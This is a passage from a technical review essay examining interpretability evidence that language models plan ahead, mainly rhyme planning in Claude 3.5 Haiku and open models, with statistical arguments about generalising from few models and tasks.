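The intervention continued throughout the story, so the OLMo result does not show that the activation at the end of one event normally determines the next event. The direction also changed the shares of the other two kinds of event.

### Layers and timescales

A model that uses information at several timescales might handle them in different layers. In *Multi-Scale Probabilistic Generation Theory*, Zhang and Dong (2025) propose that text generation has a global scale for topic and style, an intermediate scale for the coherence of sentences and paragraphs, and a local scale for word choice. They assign each layer to a scale based on how far its attention reaches, how sharply its representations differ from those of neighbouring layers, and which properties probes can read from it.

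Zhang and Dong tested the claim on GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, all from 2018 or 2019. Only GPT-2 is a plain next-token predictor. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and T5 has a separate encoder for its input. In GPT-2, they classified layers 0–2 as local, 3–8 as intermediate and 9–12 as global. The average attention distance rose from 12.5 tokens in the lowest layer to 36.2 in the highest.

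Zhang and Dong's interventions don't separate the scales well. Amplifying GPT-2's local layers increased the variety of its vocabulary by about 7%, which fits the theory, but amplifying the global layers had the same effect, and so did shifting the activations of the intermediate layers. Amplifying the intermediate layers produced 25% more sentences, and the sentences were shorter. With four interventions, three scales and six measures, there were at least 72 comparisons for GPT-2. Zhang and Dong list six as significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce three or four.

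It is also unclear which model versions the paper used. It lists GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and T5 with 11 billion, but the layer counts it gives belong to much smaller versions. It says the theory has been validated only up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Other work supports a looser connection between depth and timescale. Pochinkov and colleagues swapped activations between two texts and found that layers about 60% to 80% of the way through the network most affected the subject of the next paragraph, although they tested only one pair of subjects. In the state-tracking models of Li and colleagues, deeper layers combined longer stretches of the sequence. But attention at any layer can reach distant tokens, so a layer's depth doesn't determine its timescale.

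### Training models to predict further ahead

Researchers can also train a model to form a hierarchy, rather than look for one that next-token training may have produced. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds extra predictions to the usual training. One small network predicts the model's next activation from the current activation and the next token. A second module summarises the last four activations in one vector, and another network predicts this summary four tokens ahead, without using the tokens in between as input. The researchers remove these additions after training, and the model generates text as usual.

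Shi and colleagues trained models of about one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

| Training method | Problems solved on the first attempt | Training speed relative to next-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 8.77% | 100% |
| Several tokens at once | 9.21% | 49% |
| Next activation | 10.58% | 83% |
| Next activation and four-token summary | 11.33% | 65% |

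The improvement in HumanEval score from 8.77% to 11.33% suggests that a model of this size could learn more useful information from the same text than it does through plain next-token training. Most of the gain came from predicting the next activation. The summary that makes the method hierarchical added only 0.75 points, or about one more of the benchmark's 164 problems. Without repeated training runs, one can't tell whether such a small difference comes from the method or from chance.

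The models were also trained on the same amount of text but used different amounts of computing time. In the time the hierarchical method took, ordinary training could have covered about 155 billion tokens. A comparison at equal computing time would show whether the extra predictions teach the model something that more text would not.

Even if the gain is real, it is weak evidence about whether ordinary models plan. The summary covers four tokens and the prediction reaches four tokens ahead, far less than the length of a paragraph or a story event. The gain also doesn't show that the behaviour was absent before the objective was added, since extra training signals can strengthen something that next-token prediction already produces.

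## Rhyme planning in one model and in later tests on others

Probes can find information about later text in a model, but they can't show whether the model uses it, so the case for planning depends on interventions. The best-known interventions tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, wrote a rhyming couplet. Five later studies tested openly available models. One concludes that planning is universal, while another finds no planning in the same couplet.

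### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model took the most likely token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

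To trace how the model produced "rabbit", the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLPs with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to draw an attribution graph, which maps how features raised or lowered one another and led to the output. Because the graph describes an imitation of Claude, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

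The graph showed an important group of features at the line break, before the second line began. Features on "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features then fed into features at the end of the second line that raise the probability of "rabbit".

Suppressing or injecting features at the line break strongly changed the probabilities of the last word. To test whether the position mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected "green", a feature from another poem, at each token separately. The swap affected the last word only at the line break.

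The planned word also influenced the words before it. At the line break, the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a", which helped produce the comparison that leads to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. These results meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for both forward and backward planning.

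The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

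The 70% measures how well an outside intervention controls the ending, not how often Claude plans unaided. The closest figure for unaided planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the right word, or the model may not have planned.

The researchers report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies, which they call existence proofs, from these successes. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why later tokens attend to the line break. The researchers show the token-by-token test for one couplet and give no comparable rate for the 25 poems. Because Claude's weights are closed, outside researchers can only look for the same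 mechanism in other models.

### Control from the rhyme word

The easiest finding to reproduce is that the model's activations at the end of the first line control the rhyme in the second. *What's the plan?* tests this in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and computed steering vectors from 85 first lines per family. They added each vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and kept whichever layer and position worked best.

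Steering changed the rhyme in every model. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme when steered about as often as they produced the correct one without steering. The exceptions were the models weakest at rhyming, such as the base version of Gemma 3 1B.

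Ma and Rui found similar control by patching activations in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used five pairs of first lines that end in words with similar meanings but different sounds. One pair was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". When they replaced the activation of "fright" with that of "fear", the model ended the next line with "appear". Patching all layers at the rhyme word produced the new rhyme in 75% to 85% of samples from the largest model of each family, but in only 1% of samples from the smallest Qwen3 model.

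This kind of control is weak evidence of planning. Every later token can attend to the rhyme word, so changing that word's activation in an early layer is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that did not use the rhyme until the end of the second line would also pass this test. *What's the plan?* still counts such control as forward planning, because its definition requires only that an earlier position encode properties of a later word and causally affect it. An activation that encodes the sound of "fright" can meet that definition even if the model has not yet selected a particular word to rhyme with it.

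### Control from the line break

Controlling the rhyme from the line break is more informative. A line break has no sound, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier tokens through attention. This shows that the model has moved rhyme information to the line break before starting the second line, but not that the information is a plan.

In *What’s the plan?*, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2, found the effect only in Gemma-3-27B. These are the shares of samples with the new rhyme when they patched all layers at one position:

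| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching one layer at a time showed the depth at which rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyme word worked well in early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of samples had the new rhyme (95% interval, 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the test used only five prompt pairs, with 20 samples each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A check using steering vectors and far more data gave the same pattern, with rates of 85% to 95% at the line break between layers 30 and 40.

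Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of them attend almost exclusively from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, while patching all five produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples. A stricter version, which changed only what these heads had read from the rhyme word, produced it in 57%, or 90% of the rate from patching the whole activation. The heads therefore work jointly, and testing them one at a time would have missed them.

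In the Gemma 3 family, probes predicted the rhyme better from the line break than from the first token after it at every size, and the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. Yet patching the line break had almost no effect at 1B, 4B and 12B, so probes alone would have given a different impression of those models. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break in such models may collect information from the rhyme word, but that later tokens don't use it.

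In Gemma 3 27B, information at the line break is enough to redirect the rhyme, but even this model can rhyme well without it. *What's the plan?* reports an experiment that prevented later tokens from attending to the rhyme word, to the line break, or to both. With both blocked, the model could no longer complete the task well. With only one blocked, it still rhymed well and its lines still led up to the rhyme, though slightly less than with both available.

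Neither size nor number of layers explains which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 9B uses it and Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, does not. Ma and Rui do not determine what in Gemma-3-27B's architecture or training sets it apart.

### A replication that changed its site

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the Claude study's token-by-token test on two small models with openly available cross-layer transcoders, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The paper's first version, from April 2026, presented the result as independent verification of the planning site.

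Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when the prompt was a single line, so Jacopin used four-line poems with the last line unfinished. In the main example, the third line ends in "about", and the fourth is "And found a hidden passage", with the final word missing. Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" words and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when the injection was at the last token of the prompt, and stayed near 0.00000005 when it was anywhere else. The effect was largest at the last token in 95 of 136 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme group. In Llama 3.2 1B, the highest probability for the main example was 0.777.

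The sharp peak resembles the one in Claude, but it occurs at the last prompt token, immediately before the rhyme word, whereas Claude's occurs at the line break, before the whole second line. A feature that promotes "around" can make the model output "around" next whether or not it had planned to. The test also can't detect any influence on intervening words, because there are none between the intervention and the target.

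Jacopin corrected the claim in a second version in July 2026, reporting that further experiments found the line break plays no causal role in either model. The replication is now limited to the finding that the effect depends on position. The corrected study is evidence that these two models don't use the line break as Claude does.

The paper also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to keep rhyme words as candidate outputs through its final layers. These words appeared as candidates in the middle layers of both models, but persisted to the end only in the 26-layer Gemma. The two models also differ in training data, tokenizer and attention design, and the corrected version describes the threshold as a hypothesis.

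### Whether the line prepares for its ending

The stricter sense of planning requires the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tests for this in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, using the carrot couplet, which the model completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit".

The researchers counted a feature as planning only if subtracting it removed the later word it encodes from the output and changed the tokens leading up to that word. If a feature mattered only immediately before the later word, they classed the case as improvisation. They left cases undecided when the later word was already in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense.

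Checking every feature at every position would take about 42 million tests for a prompt of 100 tokens, since the model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each. So the researchers first found a circuit of 20,000 to 30,000 feature activations that recovered at least 60% of the model's prediction, then searched within it. Nothing met the criteria for planning at any point in the line. The circuit for "habit" contained features for sounds and for compulsion, the latter responding to phrases such as "had to grab" and "must". The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

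That conclusion fits Jacopin's finding that the line break was inert in the base version of the same model. But the test could miss planning in two ways. A plan could involve features outside the circuit. The search also looks for features that encode a particular later word, so it could miss a model that prepares for a sound without having chosen a word.

*What's the plan?* uses the text itself to measure whether a line prepares for its rhyme. The researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the second line prepares for its rhyme, the new word should belong to the original rhyme family more often than chance. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even to a reader who hasn't seen the first line.

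All 23 models scored above chance. When the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, its lines led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one. Since the first line stayed the same, this rules out the possibility that the second line fits the rhyme only because it continues the first line's subject. But the test removes only the last word, so a single adjective such as "golden" may be enough to pass it. The test therefore shows that preparation starts before the last word, but not how long before.

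Evidence from inside the models suggests that much of it starts late. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers found two attention heads that carried most of the steering effect in the four couplets they analysed. Giving only these heads their steered activations, in an otherwise unsteered model, recovered 59% to 93% of the effect. The heads attend to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but usually make a significant difference only towards its end.

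Hanna and Ameisen found a similar process in Qwen-3 models. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, and the two studies use closely related methods. They collected 985 first lines and had each model complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed in about 60% of cases, or 80% when a shared vowel counted as a rhyme.

In the larger models, the circuits contained features that become active when a line of verse is about to end. Partway through the second line, these features caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and copy features for its rhyming sound. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", for example, the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model wrote most of the second line with little planning.

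To test whether the models prepare a rhyme in advance, they intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and amplifying those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, and in up to 60% when a shared vowel counted as a rhyme. This meets their definition of forward planning.

The intervention also changed words in the middle of the line, which could look like backward planning. To check, the researchers removed the last word from the line written with steering and from the line written without it, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to suit the new rhyme, that line should have led to the rhyme more often, but the two lines did so equally often. With steering off, the model still ended the steered line with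 the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases.

An intervention can disturb a line without making it suit the new ending, so a change in the intermediate words is not enough to show that the model prepared for the ending. The evidence in the Claude study is stronger, because "like a" suits "rabbit" and "a powerful" suits "habit". However, that judgement rests on reading a few lines, and a swap test of this kind on the 25 poems would have quantified it.

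Hanna and Ameisen found hints of planning over a few words. Some circuits in the 14B model contained a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models toward a target word on 100 neutral story openings. The larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit the target, for instance by writing "had a recurring dream" to reach "dream". But few outputs contained the target, made sense and adapted the preceding words, and the features occurred in only a small minority of couplets.

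### Articles, answers and code

Planning is easier to detect when grammar forces an early choice. Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks in which a short word has to agree with one that the model hasn't yet written:

| Task | What the prompt asks for | Planned word | Word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | The job of a person who looks after financial records | accountant | an |
| is/are | How many of five dogs remain after four have gone | 1 | is |
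| el/la | The Spanish name of the sea animal with eight tentacles | pulpo (octopus) | el |

The Spanish word "pulpo" is masculine, so its article is "el" and not "la".

In the first task, every model chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the 14B model did as well on "an", which is rarer in English. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", and performance on "an" rose smoothly with size between 1.7 and 14 billion. In the is/are task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still chose the wrong verb, writing things like "there are 1 dog".

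The circuits contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", at the point where the model chose the article. Setting these features to zero in cases the model had solved made it less likely to choose "an". Multiplying them by five in cases it had failed made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not. Neither intervention had much effect on "a", which the models seem to produce by default.

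Hanna and Ameisen tested whether promoting "accountant" also promotes "an" simply because the two have similar representations. When they repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, the effects became much weaker. The planned word must therefore act partly through other features, including ones that promote the right article. This is good evidence of backward planning, though only one word ahead. They also considered whether a model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, but argued that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

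The Spanish experiments were less successful. The features there responded to the English word for the answer, which has no grammatical gender and so can't determine whether the article should be "el" or "la".

*What's the plan?* reports the same kind of influence in all 23 models. The researchers used 20 pairs of nouns, such as "elephant" and "whale", and questions that strongly suggest one noun in a pair. Steering the model towards the other noun at the question mark changed the answer and shifted the balance between "a" and "an" before the noun appeared. This is consistent with small Qwen-3 models failing to produce "an", because steering can shift a probability in a model that still usually picks the wrong article.

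One noun in every pair begins with a vowel and the other with a consonant, so the steering vector may carry information about the article. If so, it could change "an" to "a" directly, without acting through the planned noun. The test with frozen features addresses this weakness in the experiment.

Planning spans slightly longer distances in computer code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies its criteria to 60 short Python problems that Gemma-2-2B had solved. In one, the program sorts a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the index "1" near the end of the line. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was predicting a comma. Subtracting that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program no longer passed its test. Within the same program, the model could plan for one token and improvise the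 next.

Some of the cases are less convincing. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the researchers trace a plan for the "2" in the factor (n+2) back to the word "find", at the eighteenth position in the prompt. When the model processes that word, it has no access to the text after it, and the prompt has probably not yet named the kind of number, so a feature there could hardly represent a plan for this formula. Subtracting the feature did make the model write a different, incorrect program, but a feature can promote "2" and disturb later text without being a plan to write "2".

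The researchers also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version on problems the tuned model had solved. The base model solved those that involved only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning, although it planned on those too. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that pretraining has already produced. This agrees with *What's the plan?*, where instruction-tuned models tended to score higher than base models on the planning measures.

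Success on one task doesn't imply success on another. The heads that transfer rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for articles and couplets in Qwen-3 and suggest that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with the cases that reduce the training loss most.

### Disagreements of fact and of definition

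The table sets out what each study counted as planning, where the researchers intervened, and what they concluded about rhyme.

| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Site tested | Intervention | Verdict on rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a later word affect that word and the ones before it | Line break, compared with other tokens | Suppressing and injecting features | Plans, with planned-word features in about half the poems |
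| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* | Gemma-2-2B | A feature encodes a later word, and subtracting it changes the tokens on the way and removes the word | Every position in a circuit | Subtracting features | Improvises |
| *What’s the plan?* | 23 open models, 1B–32B | An earlier position controls the rhyme, and the line makes that rhyme likelier | Rhyme word and line break | Steering vectors | Universal, but weaker in small models |
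| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | A representation causes a later word and a context that suits it | End of the first line | Suppressing and amplifying features | Forward planning in larger models, no strong backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B–70B | Replacing an activation redirects the rhyme | Rhyme word and line break | Patching, checked with steering | Line break active only in Gemma-3-27B |
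| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | An early commitment that later layers don't reverse | Every token of the prompt | Suppressing and injecting features | Effect at the last prompt token, none at the line break |

Different definitions of planning explain most of the sharpest apparent conflict, in which *What’s the plan?* reports universal planning and Ma and Rui find a planning site in only one of 14 models. *What’s the plan?* counts control of the rhyme from either the rhyme word or the line break as planning, whereas Ma and Rui ask whether the information has moved to the line break. Both studies found that the rhyme word controls the rhyme in nearly all the models they tested. They also found that the line break controls it in Gemma 3 27B but has little or no control in the Qwen3 and Llama models.

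Claude and Gemma-2-2B gave opposite results on the same couplet, but the results don't contradict each other because they concern different models. The closest open counterparts to Claude are Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering these two models at the line break changed the rhyme and produced lines that led up to the new rhyme. The steering vectors represented a family of rhymes, though, so the results don't show that either model had chosen a particular word such as "rabbit".

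It is also unclear how much Claude's rhyme planning depends on the line break. *What's the plan?* points out that the Claude study did not analyse activations on the last word of the first line. Injecting a word feature worked only at the line break, but nobody has reported blocking attention to that token in Claude, as the researchers did in Gemma. Claude might also have a second route from the rhyme word.

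Findings on Qwen models may conflict. *What's the plan?* reports that their lines lead up to the rhyme, including when steered, while Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines suit the new rhyme no better than the original lines do. One test removed the first line, so any advantage had to come from the second line itself. The other kept the first line and steered the model towards the new rhyme. That steering might produce the rhyme after almost any wording, which would hide a small amount of preparation. The tests also used different steering methods and prompts. Running both on the same lines would show whether the results conflict.

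Jacopin concludes that the rhyme plan in Gemma 2 2B is invisible to six standard methods, including steering vectors and patching, because none of them changed the rhyme. This is harder to reconcile with the other studies, since Ma and Rui redirected the rhyme by patching in models as small as one billion parameters. The results probably differ because Jacopin applied steering and patching at the last token of the prompt, while Ma and Rui patched the rhyme word itself. Jacopin also required one specific target word to become the top prediction, while Ma and Rui accepted any word with the right rhyme. The failures therefore reflect that position and target more than where a small model keeps information about rhyme.

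All the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't establish what current frontier models do. Extrapolating from model size gives conflicting results. In Qwen-3, both kinds of planning improved as the models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model tested, still took its rhyme from the last word of the first line.

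## What one model and one task can establish

### Existence and prevalence

The rabbit couplet is a counterexample to the general claim that a model which writes one token at a time cannot prepare a word several tokens ahead, and one good counterexample is enough to refute that claim. This one is good because the intervention by Lindsey and colleagues worked only at the line break, and changed the words leading up to the ending as well as the ending itself.

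The couplet doesn't show that next-token prediction alone produces planning, because Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further after pretraining. The base version of Gemma-2-2B also planned in some of the Python problems, which partly fills this gap.

One large next-token predictor that doesn't plan its rhymes could in principle refute the claim that they all do. But it is harder to show that a model doesn't plan than to show that it does, because a search that finds no plan, like the one in Gemma-2-2B, may have missed one.

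Studying one model on one task leaves most of the questions people have about planning unanswered. It can't establish how many models plan or at what size planning starts. Another model that passes the same test may use a different mechanism. The architecture, training text or training objective might be responsible for the planning, and one finished model isn't enough to determine which.

### How many models it takes

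Suppose a share p of all models shows an effect, and researchers test n models picked at random. The chance that all n show it is pⁿ. If all n do, researchers can reject, by the usual 95% standard, any p that makes this chance less than 5%. The lowest plausible share solves pⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Models tested, all showing the effect | 95% lower bound on the share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
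| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 23 | 88% |
| 59 | 95% |

One success is compatible with as few as 5% of models having the effect. Even that lower bound holds only if the researchers chose the model before they knew the result and would have reported a failure. If they kept looking until they found a model that worked, their success shows only that at least one model has the effect.

Mixed results also leave a lot of uncertainty. Ma and Rui found that the line break controlled the rhyme in one of 14 models. If those models were independent draws, the 95% confidence interval for the share of models where this happens would run from 0.2% to 34%.

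They are not independent draws, and neither are the 23 models in *What's the plan?*, which all passed its tests but come from only four families. Models in a family usually share most of their training text, their tokenizer and their design, and an instruction-tuned model starts from the weights of its base version. If members of a family always agreed, the 23 models would amount to four draws, and the lower bound would fall from 88% to 47%. The line break works in Gemma-3-27B but not in Gemma-3-12B, so members don't always agree, and the right figure is somewhere in between. A sixth Qwen model still adds less evidence than the first model from a new developer, though even that model would probably be a transformer trained on much of the same web text.

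Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats a model as one combination of architecture, starting parameters and training data. He points out that the models people can study are not a representative sample of the possible ones, because developers built them for commercial or research purposes. The bound therefore applies to models like those tested, and extending it to a different kind of model requires a separate argument.

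### Why more prompts don't help

The share of models with an effect is one quantity, and the average size of the effect is another. Suppose researchers measure how often an intervention changes the output, in M models on T tasks, with n prompts for each combination. If they picked the models and tasks at random, the average over all of them has the variance

s_m²/M + s_t²/T + s_mt²/(MT) + s_e²/(MTn).

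Each s is a standard deviation. The terms s_m and s_t measure variation between models and between tasks. The term s_mt measures variation specific to combinations of model and task, such as a model that plans in verse but not in code, and s_e measures variation between prompts. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

As an illustration, let the four deviations be 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.50. These are assumptions, although 0.50 is the standard deviation of any yes-or-no outcome that occurs half the time. For one model, one task and 1,000 prompts, the variance is 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.00025, and the standard error is 0.27. The prompts contribute almost nothing to this error, so it would still be 0.27 with 100,000 prompts.

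Spreading the same 1,000 prompts over more models and tasks does much better:

| Models | Tasks | Prompts for each combination | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.08 |

A study of one model and one task can't estimate s_m or s_t, because it varies neither the model nor the task. It can report only the error from prompts, which in this example is 0.016, about one-seventeenth of the total. That figure is correct for a claim about this model on this task, but misleading if the result is read as a fact about language models in general.

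The same applies to the 25 poems in which Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. That figure has a standard error of about nine percentage points as an estimate for Claude on poems of that kind, but the standard error would be about 29 points, under the assumptions above, as an estimate for models and tasks in general. The five prompt pairs behind Ma and Rui's patching results are a small sample even for conclusions about couplets alone.

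An average across models can also hide large differences between them. In the four models tabulated earlier, patching the line break changed the rhyme in 17.5% of samples on average, but the patch worked most of the time in Gemma-3-27B and almost never in the other three.

### One task, several circuits

The formula treats each task as a single thing, but a model may handle different versions of a task in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks that researchers often use to study circuits, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter without changing what the model had to work out. In one of the tasks, entity binding, the prompt lists objects and boxes, as in "The key is in box D, the rose is in box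 C", and the model has to name the object in a given box. Some variants differ only in the correct object's position in the list, from first to eighth.

For each variant, they found a circuit and measured its faithfulness,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is how strongly the output favours the right answer over a wrong one. G is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything outside it disrupted, and ∅ is the model with every component disrupted. A circuit that fully reproduces the model's behaviour scores 1. They then tested each circuit on other variants of its task, always within the same model.

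The circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in seven pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

These totals probably make circuits look less portable than they are. Rai and colleagues counted a failure whenever the drop in faithfulness exceeded sampling noise, so some of the failures may be small. Entity binding also supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Of the other 35, 15 (43%) transferred both ways, compared with 32% overall. Even when transfer failed in both directions, the two circuits shared a median of 45% of their combined connections.

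High faithfulness doesn't guarantee a single mechanism either. In Llama-3.1, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. Searching for one circuit on an even mixture of the two tasks produced a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, but it consisted almost entirely of pieces from the two separate circuits. A circuit extracted from a mixed set of couplets might likewise combine a mechanism for planned rhymes with one for improvised rhymes, and would look like a good explanation of both.

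The number of mechanisms a task involves depends partly on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 kinds of problem according to the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each kind, Sun ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2B by importance, and compared the rankings. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the 64 kinds fall into about five groups. At 0.4, they form one group, and as the threshold approaches 1, every kind becomes its own group. The groups did correspond to something in the model's behaviour, since its accuracy could change by more than 20% when the longer number came second instead of first.

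### Circuits that recur everywhere

A circuit that does recur may be one that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked for this using six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components that mattered most to the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

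They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed the task's own circuit, then removed the circuits of the other tasks instead, and compared the losses in accuracy. They did all this twice, once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the components and once with single neurons inside the MLPs:

| Unit | Consistency (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
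|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The circuits of heads and MLPs were therefore consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing the circuit for Boolean logic, say, would typically damage addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs, which probably do work that any prediction needs. Neurons were specific to their tasks, but few recurred from one example to the next.

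These figures come from one method of estimating importance. A second method gave the same contrast but selected different components. When both methods were applied to the same task and model, their circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. The circuits that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Researchers who study the same task with different methods may therefore find circuits that differ more than those one researcher finds for two tasks.

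Two models might share large MLPs that every task needs, but that resemblance would have little to do with rhyme. To claim convincingly that the models share a rhyme circuit, researchers would have to show that removing the circuit harms rhyming more than it harms unrelated tasks.

The planning studies mostly use features, and in a check on Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that features behave much like neurons. The low consistency is unsurprising for planned words, because a feature for "rabbit" should not be active in a couplet that ends in "night". If anything recurs between couplets, it is more likely to be the route by which the model selects a rhyme word and passes it on.

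### What counts as the same mechanism

Trott lists five ways mechanisms in two models might correspond. The examples in the last column below, which are not Trott's, apply the list to rhyme planning.

| Axis | What the two models have in common | Example for rhyme planning |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | An activation that determines the coming rhyme word |
| Positional | Where the components are in the network | Heads about halfway through the layers |
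| Developmental | When the components appear in training | Control from the line break emerges after a similar amount of text |
| Relational | How the components connect to others | Heads that carry the sound from the rhyme word to the line break |
| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | Rhyme families arranged in a similar pattern |

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four axes as ways to strengthen or refine the comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B meet that minimum at least roughly, since changing the line break redirects the rhyme in both. It is unknown whether they also match on the relational axis, because the Claude study did not trace the attention heads involved.

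To try out two of the axes, Trott studied previous-token heads in the Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each size. He measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token at 16 points in training. In all four sizes, the heads emerged after about 1,000 steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads eventually attended more strongly to the previous token.

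The heads were much less consistent in where they formed than in when. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. A mechanism can therefore develop around the same point in training but in different layers, even when the models differ only in their seed.

The study makes generalisation look somewhat easier than it usually is. Trott chose a very simple mechanism because it would generalise more easily, and measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. The correlations are also high partly because the curves rise sharply at about the same time, and any two quantities that do so will correlate strongly.

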